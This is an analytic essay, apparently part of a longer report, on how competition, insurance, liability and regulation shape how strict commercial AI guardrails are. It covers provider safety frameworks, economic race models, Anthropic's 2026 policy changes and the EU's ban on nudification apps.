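Insurance could raise or lower a firm's private cost. A policy that pays for AI accidents whatever guardrails the firm uses gives it less reason to be careful, while one that charges less for better guardrails gives it more. Insurers are still deciding whether to cover AI at all.

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced three exclusions for generative AI (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). They apply to commercial general liability insurance, the basic cover many businesses buy against claims by outsiders. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel and some misuse of other people's advertising ideas. Another excludes only personal and advertising injury. The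 third excludes bodily injury and property damage under the part of a policy that covers a firm's products and completed work.

These exclusions could leave a health app without cover for a patient's injury, or a marketing agency without cover for a copied slogan. A traveller who only loses a refund has suffered none of the listed injuries, so the travel agency would normally claim on its professional liability (errors and omissions) insurance. But Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, reports that AI exclusions are spreading through these policies too, and that most businesses haven't checked theirs.

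Jones Day (2026) points out that the ISO exclusions are optional. Other policies may still cover some AI losses, as cyber insurance may for a privacy breach. The law firm Fenwick says that insurers are adding explicit AI wording to policies that didn't mention it, more often to exclude AI than to cover it. Lathrop GPM, another law firm, describes "absolute" exclusions that remove cover for any claim involving AI. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers are instead writing AI cover into their policies, while American insurers remain focused on exclusions.

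It is unclear how many businesses have lost cover. Alana McMullin, a partner at Lathrop GPM, told Jergler that more insurers were asking state regulators to let them use the ISO exclusions, but that nobody yet knew how broadly each would apply them. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, found the market still split in September, with no clear standard. If a policy doesn't mention AI, the firm and its insurer may argue over who pays.

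An insurance exclusion gives a large firm more reason to be careful, because the firm has to pay claims from its own funds. It may do less for a small firm. Suppose a marketing agency with $50,000 in assets causes $400,000 of harm. Without insurance, it can pay at most $50,000, and the victims bear at least $350,000. The agency would have no more to lose if the harm were $4 million. With insurance, the victims would have a better chance of recovering their losses, and the insurer would have a reason to inspect the agency's guardrails before covering it.

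A business customer can also insist on safeguards, and it has most reason to do so when its own people would be harmed. The employer choosing a travel agency is buying advice for its staff, who will complain to its travel manager if the chatbot misleads them. The employer could require human review of legal answers, or make the agency promise to compensate travellers for mistakes, but it has much less reason to protect the hotel. There is little evidence on how often buyers ask for such terms, and a buyer that asks only for proof of insurance may receive a certificate for a policy that excludes AI.

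## How model providers respond to the demand

A travel agency that finds its chatbot too strict needs a provider to supply something less restrictive, unless it runs an open-weight model itself. The argument's fifth premise is that providers will supply this when firms want it. In early 2026 a provider drew news coverage for keeping a limit and losing a customer, but clear cases of a provider relaxing a guardrail because customers complained or left are much harder to find.

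### Loosening for some customers only

Providers can set different levels of strictness for different customers. Suppose a provider has 1,000 business customers, and loosening its default setting would cost it $2 million a year in complaints and bad publicity. It would not loosen the default to keep one customer that pays $50,000. But if it can loosen the setting for that customer alone, and the customer is typical, the expected cost is only about $2,000.

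But customers who ask for looser settings may be riskier than average. If this customer were 30 times as risky, the expected cost would be $60,000, and the provider would do better to refuse. Providers therefore have a reason to offer slightly looser settings to anyone and to check customers who want more.

Under the providers' published settings, Google lets any developer switch off its adjustable filters, but Microsoft requires approval to switch off its own, and OpenAI reduces refusals only for vetted security companies.

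Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's current framework for managing catastrophic risks, includes a similar arrangement. It lists both filters and exemptions for trusted users among its protections against chemical and biological weapons. This makes sense because a filter can be broader if legitimate researchers have a way past it. But approval for an exemption takes time, and a young biotechnology firm competing for a contract might not get it before the customer decides.

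Providers loosen restrictions most when they release a model openly, because they give up most of their control over its later use. Google DeepMind's safety framework of September 2025 allows weaker security for a model if the company judges that the benefits of open release outweigh the risks. Under Meta's framework of February 2025, the company also weighs benefits against risks when deciding how to release models below its most serious risk threshold. Neither policy mentions firms that want fewer refusals. A company may release a model openly for other reasons, such as attracting developers, but firms that want fewer refusals can still download it.

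### Business access and the public chat product

Businesses usually reach a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send it requests. The public mostly uses the provider's website or app. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested whether the website is stricter than the API. During one week in October 2025, they sent 100 statements about religion, politics, sexuality, hate speech and other sensitive subjects to OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They sent each statement through both the website and the API, used the same opening instruction, and left the API's safety settings unchanged.

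Judges then compared the two answers to each statement and decided which was more moderated, for example because it contained more warnings or avoided the question. Two of the researchers judged together, and two AI models judged separately. The table gives the number of pairs, out of 100, in which each judge found one route stricter.

| Judge | Gemini: website stricter | Gemini: API stricter | ChatGPT: website stricter | ChatGPT: API stricter |
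|---|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 9 | 18 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 | 6 | 78 | 5 |

All the judges rated the website stricter more often than the API, but the size of the gap varied widely. In the researchers' ratings, the gap was only two pairs for each model, which could easily be chance. GPT-4o's ratings showed larger gaps, but those could easily be chance too. Claude Haiku's ratings showed a very large gap for ChatGPT, but they matched the researchers' ratings on only 14% of those pairs.

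Lipphardt and colleagues also used a classifier that labels each answer separately. It labelled 86% of ChatGPT's website answers as moderated, compared with 26% of its API answers. For Gemini, the share was lower on the website (78%) than through the API (89%).

The two routes also differed in answer length, which has little to do with filters. ChatGPT's website answers were about twice as long as its API answers, so they had more room for warnings. Gemini's API answers were about a third longer than its website answers. Lipphardt and colleagues say they can't tell whether the differences between the two routes come from deliberate policy or technical causes.

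Business access may well be somewhat looser, especially for ChatGPT, but this study is weak evidence that providers loosened it to please firms. A provider might be stricter on its own website because children use it, or because an embarrassing answer there would carry the provider's name. API access isn't always permissive. The researchers wanted to use Gemini as a third AI judge, but its API blocked all their attempts to have it judge moderation, on safety grounds.

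### A refusal that lost a customer

The clearest case of a provider losing business over a limit is Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department. According to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, Anthropic refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. In response, the department cut its use of Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for classified networks. OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's safety worries, but critics think the agreement still leaves the military a great deal of freedom, including to monitor US citizens.

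Anthropic's refusal counts against the premise if the premise is about every provider, but a customer needs only one provider to agree. Suppose each provider has an 80% chance of refusing a request, and they decide independently. A customer then has a 67% chance of finding one that agrees among five providers, and an 89% chance among ten. Real providers face similar laws and watch one another, so their decisions aren't independent and these chances are probably too high. Still, the premise can hold for the market even if most providers refuse.

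Unlike a travel agency, the Defense Department was not trying to beat a commercial rival, and it could put political pressure on Anthropic that no ordinary customer could. The dispute was also about permitted uses, not about a model refusing harmless work.

Refusing may also have won Anthropic some customers. Axios reports that its app rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the days after the dispute. Some of the new users probably approved of the refusal, and others may have just heard of Claude for the first time. Ordinary refusals seem to lose providers business, since Kireyev and Vitorino estimate that weaker open models gained market share on risky requests that proprietary models refused.

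### Safeguards that depend on rivals

A provider may also loosen its guardrails because another provider has weaker ones. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examined this for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in London. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published frameworks for managing severe AI risks. At least six of them referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors, which is the risk that a company's model adds to what rivals' models already create.

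OpenAI's clause, introduced in April 2025, was the most detailed. It allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer.

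Anthropic said in its version at the time that it might lower its safeguards in a similar situation, because its own contribution to the risk would be small. It promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government for regulation. The other four companies were less specific. Google DeepMind, for example, said it might adjust a model's security level if similar public models had weaker security. Microsoft said it considered what a model adds to the tools already available, including open-weight models. A single open release can therefore change what other companies consider an acceptable risk.

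The reasoning behind these clauses is sometimes sound. If a terrorist can already get full help from one model, strict safeguards on another may prevent very little. But a company making this argument has to show that the rival's model is dangerous, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that loosening its own would add little to the total risk. Williams and colleagues think all three are hard to show. Companies keep some safeguards secret, and they struggle to assess even their own models. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections before it had determined whether the model needed them. A company under commercial pressure may also be too ready to believe that its rivals are careless.

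The argument is weak for accidents, because the harm grows with the number of users. Suppose two chatbots have 10 million users each. The careless one gives dangerous health advice to 1 user in 100,000, and the careful one to 1 in a million, so 110 people in total receive such advice. If the careful company lowers its safeguards to match its rival's, the number rises to 200.

The argument is more plausible for deliberate misuse, since an attacker can choose the least protected model. But Williams and colleagues point out that even then, the attacker may not know which model that is, or may gain more by using two models together.

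Small increases in risk can also add up. If six companies each make a change that raises total risk by 2%, the total rises by nearly 13%, although each company could call its own change minor. OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's would limit how far it could lower them, but that limit would still depend on the least careful company.

These clauses concern severe harm, such as help with biological weapons, not everyday restrictions such as whether a travel chatbot may answer questions about refunds. A company can invoke them because of what rivals do, not because of what customers ask for. None of the six frameworks states that strict safeguards put a company at a competitive disadvantage, although Williams and colleagues suspect that some companies worry about this. A company that lost customers to a less careful rival would have more reason to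 use its clause, but the brief gives no example of a company that has used one.

### Anthropic's changes in 2026

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped a policy commitment to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the company's main justification as a collective action problem. Anthropic argued that if it slowed down alone, less responsible developers could take the lead. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

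The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic still promises to delay in one situation, when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic is therefore free to continue in a close race, although Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests that this is when developers are most tempted to neglect safety.

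thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical commentary, objects that nothing in the policy has to happen before Anthropic can release a model. If competitors have strong safety measures, the commentary explains, Anthropic plans at least to match them, unless it makes a considerable effort and fails.

If Anthropic goes ahead partly because rivals' models are also dangerous, its own rules require it to publish how its safeguards compare with theirs, as far as it knows. If that argument plays a major role, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report.

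The February change weakened Anthropic's promise to wait, but it had less effect on the guardrails that customers encounter. Under the current version, in force since July, Anthropic plans to keep its filters against chemical and biological weapons at least as robust as its first ones, regardless of what competitors do. GovAI, Semafor and Axios all emphasise rivalry between developers in their accounts of the change, and none mentions customers who wanted fewer refusals.

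In September, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom and that developers must improve their models more slowly.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the aim was to let safety and security keep up with development. Anthropic separately delayed training its next model. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei saying this delay could last longer if the company was "not satisfied" with its progress by January.

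In February, Anthropic declined to promise that it would pause alone, but in November it paused anyway. This doesn't break its policy, under which it would strongly consider pausing even in situations its commitments don't cover. But a company can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes, so rivals and customers can rely on it less than on a binding promise.

The pause is evidence against a simple version of the premise, because Anthropic is withholding a product that customers presumably want. But firms can still buy its existing models, so the pause hurts them less than a stricter filter on a model they already use. Investors do not seem to have minded either. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news, though share prices move for many reasons. If the pause leads to more accurate filters, customers could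 also get fewer unnecessary refusals.

### When rivalry hurries a release

Economists have also modelled how competition affects a developer's decision to release an AI system or wait. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies two firms that can each release a system now, or test it first and release it a period later. The system is unsafe with probability λ. A firm with the market to itself earns 1 per period if its system is safe and pays L in liability if it is not. Two firms that release together share the market equally. If one releases a safe system first, it keeps more than half the market, a share k, after the other firm enters.

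The simplest case is one in which testing always reveals an unsafe system. The expected first-period profit from an early release by one firm is

E = (1 − λ) − λL

If E is negative, the two firms earn more in total by waiting. But each can gain a lead by going first, and that lead is worth

P = δ × s × (k − ½)

Here, s is the probability that both systems are safe, and δ is the weight on second-period profits. If P is larger than the expected loss from early release, both firms release early and end up worse off than if they had both waited. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom.

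Suppose a system has a 20% chance of being unsafe and L is 4.5, so E is −0.1. Let δ be 1 and s be 0.72. If the first firm would keep 70% of the market, P is about 0.14, and both release early. If it would keep only 55%, P is about 0.04, and both wait. At 60%, P is about 0.07, and each firm does whatever it expects the other to do. Each expects to lose less from an early release if its rival also releases, because the two share the expected loss. Choi and colleagues attribute a race that starts this way to the fear of missing out.

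Similar technology makes a race more likely. If the first firm would keep 65% of the market and the two systems' risks are unrelated, P is 0.096, just below the expected loss of 0.1. If the systems are instead certain to be both safe or both unsafe, s rises from 0.64 to 0.8, P rises to 0.12, and both firms release early. The lead is worth more because, if one firm's system is safe, its rival's is then certain to be safe too.

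Competition can also make firms too slow. When testing is poor and the two systems are very similar, each firm may prefer to wait and learn from the other's release whether the technology is safe. They may then release less than would maximise their joint profit. Choi and colleagues find that, for a given first-mover advantage, low risk tends to lead to a race, higher risk to too much waiting, and very high risk to no early release, even if the firms cooperate.

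The model covers when to release a system, not how strict to make it, but the two decisions overlap when a developer releases a system before its filters are ready. The model may also apply to downstream firms. Two travel agencies that rent the same AI model, for example, share most of its risks. Both might hurry to offer a looser chatbot if the first to do so would keep its new customers. Otherwise, each might wait to see whether the other gets sued.

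### Commitments and the number of developers

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues more directly address how many rivals is too many, using a model in which companies race to build artificial general intelligence. Each company divides limited resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is spread over more companies, they devote more of it to speed, so the technology arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it does.

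Giving each firm more resources always makes the technology arrive sooner, but its effect on the danger depends on the number of firms. With few competitors, extra resources may make the outcome safer, according to UChicago Harris (2026), because firms can spend more on safety as well as speed. The effect reverses once there are so many firms that they keep racing even though they expect winning to leave them worse off.

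In the model, if one company can convincingly commit to a slower and safer approach, its competitors slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. In February, Anthropic feared the opposite, that rivals would continue without it. The disagreement is partly about whether rivals would believe a promise to slow down and partly about whether they would care. Every firm in the model suffers from a catastrophe, so a rival that believes the promise has a reason to slow down. But a developer that thinks the danger is remote might see an opportunity to get ahead.

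Both models describe rivalry between developers and leave out business customers that want fewer refusals. In both, providers might neglect safety even if no customer asked them to. So if providers loosened their guardrails as competition grew, that alone would not show that demand was the cause.

### Demand and other causes

Each possible cause of loosening should leave somewhat different evidence.

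| Cause | What one would expect to see | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Customer demand | Most loosening where refusals cost customers most | Reduced refusals for approved security companies |
| Safer models or better filters | Fewer refusals of harmless requests and no increase in harm | Google's optional filters, off by default for recent models |
| Politics | Changes that follow a government's demands | The Defense Department's pressure on Anthropic |
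| Rivalry among providers | Changes that follow a competitor's progress | Anthropic's February policy |

Vetted access for security work is probably the best evidence of customer demand. Defenders complain loudly about refusals, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both created programmes for them. But defenders also protect other people's systems, so a provider might help them even if it gained no business. OpenAI also forbids using Daybreak in customer-facing products, where a firm would most want it to beat a rival.

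Google turns its extra filter off by default for newer models, which it says are safe enough without it. If so, this mostly removes unnecessary blocking. But a company that only wanted to attract developers would choose the same setting and might give the same explanation. Distinguishing these possibilities would require testing the models on harmful and harmless requests with the filter on and off.

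Another difficulty is that a service can become less restricted without the model provider having to change what its models will write, as happened with AI Dungeon. Once Latitude sent the requests that OpenAI's filter flagged to Latitude's own models, players got a looser service, but someone who looked only at OpenAI's settings would have missed the change.

Even clear evidence of demand would not show whether competition by rank caused it, since firms without rivals also dislike needless refusals. To isolate the effect of rank, a researcher would need to know which firms asked for looser settings and when, then check whether requests rose before contests for large contracts. Providers may have these records, since some require customers to apply for looser settings, but none seems to have published them.

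## Rules and reward schemes that change the choice

Customers, courts and governments can also influence how far a firm loosens its model. In the guardrail model, a firm's looseness is W × k × g(0) / D, where W is the prize gap, k is the performance gained by loosening fully, g(0) measures how likely a near tie is, and D is the firm's private cost. A further term, q, is the chance that full loosening causes an accident that makes the firm lose the contest. In the standard example, both firms choose a looseness of 0.71. The table shows how much each term would have to change to halve that.

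| Term | Who could change it | Standard example | Value that halves looseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize gap, W | The customer | $100 million | $50 million |
| Performance gained, k | The customer or the provider | 5 points | 2.5 points |
| Private cost, D | Courts and regulators | $20 million | $40 million |
| Chance of losing the contest, q | The customer or an auditor | 0 | About 0.11 |

### Smaller prizes and moderate winners

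The employer could give 60% of its travel to the winning agency and 40% to the loser. The prize gap would fall from $100 million to $20 million, and looseness from 0.71 to 0.14. But in Lazear and Rosen's model, effort falls in the same proportion, so the agencies would also do much less to improve their chatbots by honest means. The employer might also lose a bulk discount.

Hvide's remedy is to keep the large prize but give it to the contestant with the most moderate output instead of the highest. Suppose the employer announces a target score and the agency that finishes closer to it wins. In the earlier gambling example, an idle contestant that raised the standard deviation of its luck from 10 to 100 still won 48.9% of the time. If the target is 10 points above its hard-working rival's expected score, the gambler wins only about 9% of the time, because most of its results are far above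 or below the target.

The target has to be above what the agencies expect to score, since an agency already on target gains nothing by working harder. With a target 10 points above the expected score, extra effort is worth about 84% as much as in an ordinary tournament.

Unfortunately, a point gained by dropping a guardrail brings an agency closer to the target just as a point from honest work does, so looseness would fall only from 0.71 to about 0.59. Hvide designed the remedy for contestants who gamble, whereas loosening a filter is often a way to gain a few fairly reliable points.

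A buyer would also find the scheme awkward to run. It would need to know a sensible target in advance, and it might have to reject an excellent chatbot for exceeding it. An agency ahead of the target could pass easy enquiries to its staff for the last few days of the month. A comparison site would have even more trouble, because its readers want to know which product is best.

A pass mark is more practical. The employer could treat every chatbot that settles 85% of enquiries as equally good, then choose between them on price or accuracy. An agency comfortably above 85% would gain nothing by loosening its guardrails, though one just below would still be tempted.

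### Scores that count mistakes

A buyer or ranking that counts mistakes as well as successes can reduce the performance gained by loosening a model's restrictions. In the earlier example, a chatbot that answers 100 legal questions settles 100 more enquiries but misleads five travellers. If the employer deducts 20 enquiries for each wrong answer, the agency gains nothing. If the employer checks only a quarter of the transcripts, it has to deduct 80 for each wrong answer it finds to have the same effect.

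The checks cost money, and someone has to know refund law well enough to recognise a wrong answer. A score that counts only harmful answers also rewards a chatbot for refusing everything, so it should count needless refusals too, as the measure Weidener and colleagues used for protein research does. Firms may still train their models to do well on the questions they expect, so a public ranking would have to keep changing the questions.

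Even more simply, the employer can fix the setting itself. If it tells both agencies to pass legal questions to staff and leaves those questions out of the score, neither agency gains by answering them. This requires no new law, but the employer will probably protect only its own travellers, not the hotel.

### A minimum standard for every rival

Governments can impose a limit on all competitors at once. If a rule caps looseness at 0.3 in the guardrail model, both firms choose 0.3 and each still wins half the time. Each firm's private cost falls from about $5.0 million to $0.9 million, so its expected net payoff rises from $45 million to $49.1 million. A firm that adopted the same limit alone, against a rival at 0.71, would expect to net only about $43.4 million, which is less than it would expect with no limit at all.

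The customer gets a chatbot that performs about 2 points worse. If accidents do twice as much damage as the firms pay for, as in the earlier example, the cap reduces total damage by about $16 million. The cap therefore benefits everyone as a group unless the customer values each point at more than about $8 million. A regulator is unlikely to know that value, so it could easily set the cap too low and prevent useful work.

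### When a weak standard lowers safety

A rule that covers only downstream firms may also change what their provider does. Laufer and colleagues suggest that if the law requires a downstream firm to reach a certain level of safety, the provider can do less safety work itself and leave more of it to the firm.

In the simplest version of Laufer and colleagues' game, the provider raises safety from zero, and the downstream firm can raise it further. Each company's cost is the square of the amount of safety it adds, and each unit of final safety earns revenue of 1. If the two companies split the revenue equally and there is no rule, each adds 0.25. Final safety is then 0.5, and each company makes a profit of 0.1875.

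Now suppose a regulator requires the downstream firm to reach a safety level of 0.4, below the current 0.5. If the provider does nothing, the firm must supply all 0.4 itself. This costs the firm 0.16 and earns it 0.2, so it still complies, but its profit falls from 0.1875 to 0.04. The provider earns 0.2 at no cost, more than its original profit of 0.1875, so it does nothing and safety falls to 0.4.

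With these numbers, a floor below 0.375 changes nothing, one between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety to the floor, and one slightly above 0.5 raises it. In the case worked through in Laufer and colleagues' proof, where the companies also renegotiate their shares of the revenue, a floor of 0.49 lowers safety only from 0.50 to 0.49.

Their more general version includes both performance and safety. They prove that some weak floor on the downstream firm will backfire whenever costs are quadratic and both companies would invest in both qualities without a rule. A floor on the provider alone never backfires in their model. No floor can backfire in a market where companies would otherwise spend nothing on safety, because that spending cannot fall.

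Higher minimum safety levels for both companies can make everyone better off. If the provider must reach 0.5 and the downstream firm must reach 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. A promise alone would not achieve this, because once the provider had supplied 0.5, the firm would earn more by stopping at 0.75. The rule prevents that, which may be one reason some companies ask for regulation.

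### Why Tsoy finds no such effect

Tsoy found that minimum standards never reduce total safety investment. In the earlier supply chain example, each agency has a safety target of 400, and the provider's training contributes 100 of that. A legal minimum of 300 changes nothing, because the agencies already exceed it. A minimum of 500 makes them add more, and the provider does at least as much as before. A rule for the provider raises total safety only if it requires more than the agencies' target, because otherwise the agencies reduce their own contribution by as much as the provider adds.

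The disagreement depends largely on who pays for the work that the provider leaves undone. In Laufer and colleagues' game, the companies fix their revenue shares before either does any safety work. When the provider stops investing, the downstream firm's safety costs rise from 0.0625 to 0.16, and the provider bears none of the increase. In Tsoy's model, the provider negotiates its fee after training the AI model, so the more work it leaves to the agencies, the less it can charge.

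The downstream firms in the two models also behave differently when there is no rule. The firm in Laufer and colleagues' model adds 0.25 to whatever level of safety it receives, because each further unit costs it more than the last. Final safety therefore depends on the provider until a floor ends that dependence. The agencies in Tsoy's model pay a constant price for each safety example, and each example helps less than the one before, so they top up to the same total whatever they receive. A floor below that total has no effect.

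Tsoy attributes the difference to the quadratic costs in Laufer and colleagues' model and to its lack of explicit competition and bargaining. They did try several kinds of bargaining over revenue, and weak floors still backfired. But in every case the companies agreed how to split the revenue before the provider invested, so the provider still lost nothing by leaving costs to its customer.

Which model fits better probably depends on the customer. A small travel agency that pays a published price for each request is closer to the firm in Laufer and colleagues' model, since the price won't fall just because the agency has to do more safety work. A large company that negotiates its own fee is closer to the firm in Tsoy's model. Nobody seems to have tested either prediction on real AI companies.

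In both models, the downstream firm can only add to the provider's safety work, but a firm that switches off a filter undoes some of it. A rule for the provider alone would therefore fail to protect the public if customers could remove the safeguards it required, and the regulator would also need to check the finished product.

### Liability and audits

Courts can make a firm pay for more of the harm it causes. In the guardrail model, a firm that pays for all the harm chooses a looseness of 0.35 instead of 0.71. This may still be too loose, because the firm wants to win. If the customer values each point of performance at $2 million, the best setting for everyone as a group is only 0.125. Firms would choose that setting only if they had to pay about 2.8 times the harm they cause.

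The gap is larger when some victims never complain. If only a quarter of misinformed travellers claim, the agency must pay each of them four times their loss for its total payments to equal the total harm. Such awards could drive careful firms out of useful work, particularly if courts sometimes hold them liable for losses their chatbots didn't cause. But Laufer and colleagues cite a model by Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore in which liability doesn't necessarily hold back new products.

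Tsoy finds that higher fines for accidents increase safety investment but reduce profits, which may slow the adoption of AI. Subsidies for safety work increase both safety and profits, but a government has to pay for them, and their effect depends on which company receives them. A subsidy to the agencies raises total safety if they are still adding to the provider's training, but if the provider already does so much that they add nothing, the subsidy has to go to the provider.

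An audit instead raises the chance that someone discovers a problem. It is especially useful before the customer chooses, when the firm can lose the whole prize if a problem is found. A longer trial also gives more travellers time to notice wrong answers, but it reduces the role of luck. If each month's luck is independent, the standard deviation of an agency's average score is half as large in a four-month trial as in a one-month trial, so each point gained by loosening is about twice as likely to decide the winner.

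With the amount of luck in a one-month trial, neither agency would loosen its guardrails at all if q were above about 0.28. With the amount in a four-month trial, q would have to be above about 0.56. A longer trial therefore reliably removes the temptation only if it reveals many more accidents. The employer might do better to keep the trial short and spend the money on reading transcripts.

### The EU's ban on nudification

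A recent European law tests the idea of a minimum standard on an extreme case, nudification apps, which use AI to turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a realistic nude image. Euronews (2026) reported that people had downloaded deepfake pornography apps more than 705 million times worldwide. The customer wants the nude image and the person in the photograph is harmed by it, so competition for customers gives the app's maker no reason to add a guardrail.

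The EU amended the AI Act, its main law on AI, to ban selling or releasing systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). It also covers general image tools that lack adequate safeguards against producing such material and can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it without significant technical changes. The full legal text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

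The second part works as a minimum standard for guardrails. In explaining the reasons for the law, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) gives refusal training, filters, usage restrictions and abuse detection as examples of safeguards. They count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. Companies that sell image tools in the EU therefore can't lawfully win customers by dropping these protections. If one company develops a much better filter, the others may eventually have to match it.

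The law prevents little useful work. It does not cover virtual clothes-fitting that exposes nothing intimate, and it allows medical images made with the patient's explicit consent. Companies may still develop the ability to generate images. Businesses that use a tool break the ban only if they make the forbidden material with it. An advertising agency may therefore make lawful pictures with an image tool that has weak safeguards, although the company that sold it the tool may be breaking the law.

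The maximum fine under the AI Act is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower. An app maker with sales of €2 million a year faces a fine of at most €140,000. If it has a 1% chance of being caught each year, the expected annual fine is at most €1,400, and the app may still be worth running. A large company with €10 billion in annual sales faces a fine of up to €700 million, and regulators can find it much more easily.

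The chance of detection is still uncertain. Before the law was final, one national regulator told Tech Policy Press that the EU had not fully settled how enforcement would work, including how national authorities and the European AI Office would divide the job (*EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear*). The ban is too new for anyone to know whether it has reduced the number of images. Some makers may add filters, and others may move to places where European regulators have little reach.

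### Postponed duties for high-risk systems

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems are much broader and cover uses such as screening job applicants and assessing people's credit, where the work is legitimate but a mistake can do serious harm. Firms that deploy these systems will have to arrange human oversight, among other duties, and some will have to assess the effects on fundamental rights. A travel chatbot that answers questions about refunds would normally fall outside these rules.

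Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, but the amendment that introduced the nudification ban also postponed them. Agent Liability EU's *Digital Omnibus AI Act delay explained 2026*, written before the amendment passed, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the fundamental rights assessments. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* gives 2 August 2028 for AI used as a safety component in products already covered by EU safety law. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), these fixed dates replaced a proposal to make the start of the rules depend on whether the supporting arrangements were ready.

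The European Parliament and Council of the EU explain that technical standards and national systems for checking compliance were late, which made the rules more burdensome than expected. Lawmakers moved much faster to ban nudification apps, which digitally undress people, since it is easier to agree on such a ban than to define how carefully a bank must supervise a credit model. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the Commission's proposal of November 2025 didn't include the ban and that the Council added it in March 2026.

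During the delay of up to 16 months, a lender that has already hired staff to review its model's decisions may have higher costs and slower answers than a rival that waits until the law requires such review. Other laws, including those on discrimination and data protection, still apply to both, but the new standard does not yet protect the careful lender from being undercut.

The amendment also changes how companies in a supply chain divide their legal duties. If a downstream firm turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, it takes over the provider's duties. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the law, the original provider must then supply documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give the firm enough technical access to test it.

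However, the original provider has no such duty if it clearly stated that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A provider could make that statement and leave the downstream firm to do the safety work alone, much as in Laufer and colleagues' model. But under another clause, a company that provides a high-risk system must have a written agreement with its suppliers on the information and technical help it needs. Suppliers of most free and open-source components are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose AI models are not.

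### Useful work and unregulated models

A strict standard does the most damage to firms whose legitimate work resembles the harm the standard is meant to prevent. Vetted access can protect some of that work without loosening anyone else's guardrails. A provider could approve a security firm's account, which would be more reliable than letting users claim authorisation in their requests. Campbell and colleagues found that such claims did not reduce refusals.

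Vetted access can make firms compete for approval. If fully loosening a model's restrictions is worth 5 points and only one of two otherwise equal security firms has approval, the other wins 36% of the time. The advantage disappears if both get approval before the contest starts. A buyer could help by announcing the contest early, and a provider could help by promising to decide on applications within a fixed number of days. Even so, established companies will usually find it easier than new ones to prove they are trustworthy, and some approved customers may misuse their access.

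Firms that can't get approval may move to an unregulated model. Kireyev and Vitorino's estimates suggest that weaker open models already attract requests that better models refuse. Suppose a rule cuts the harm done by each firm that stays with a regulated model from 10 units to 5, but each firm that leaves for an unregulated one does 40. Total harm then rises if more than one firm in seven leaves.

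A rule that covers the finished product reduces this problem, because a firm can't escape it by changing models. The nudification ban, for example, applies to systems on the EU market, whoever trained the underlying model. The ban is much harder to enforce against someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately. A regulator setting a standard therefore has to consider both how much harm it prevents among those who comply and how many people will switch to such a model.
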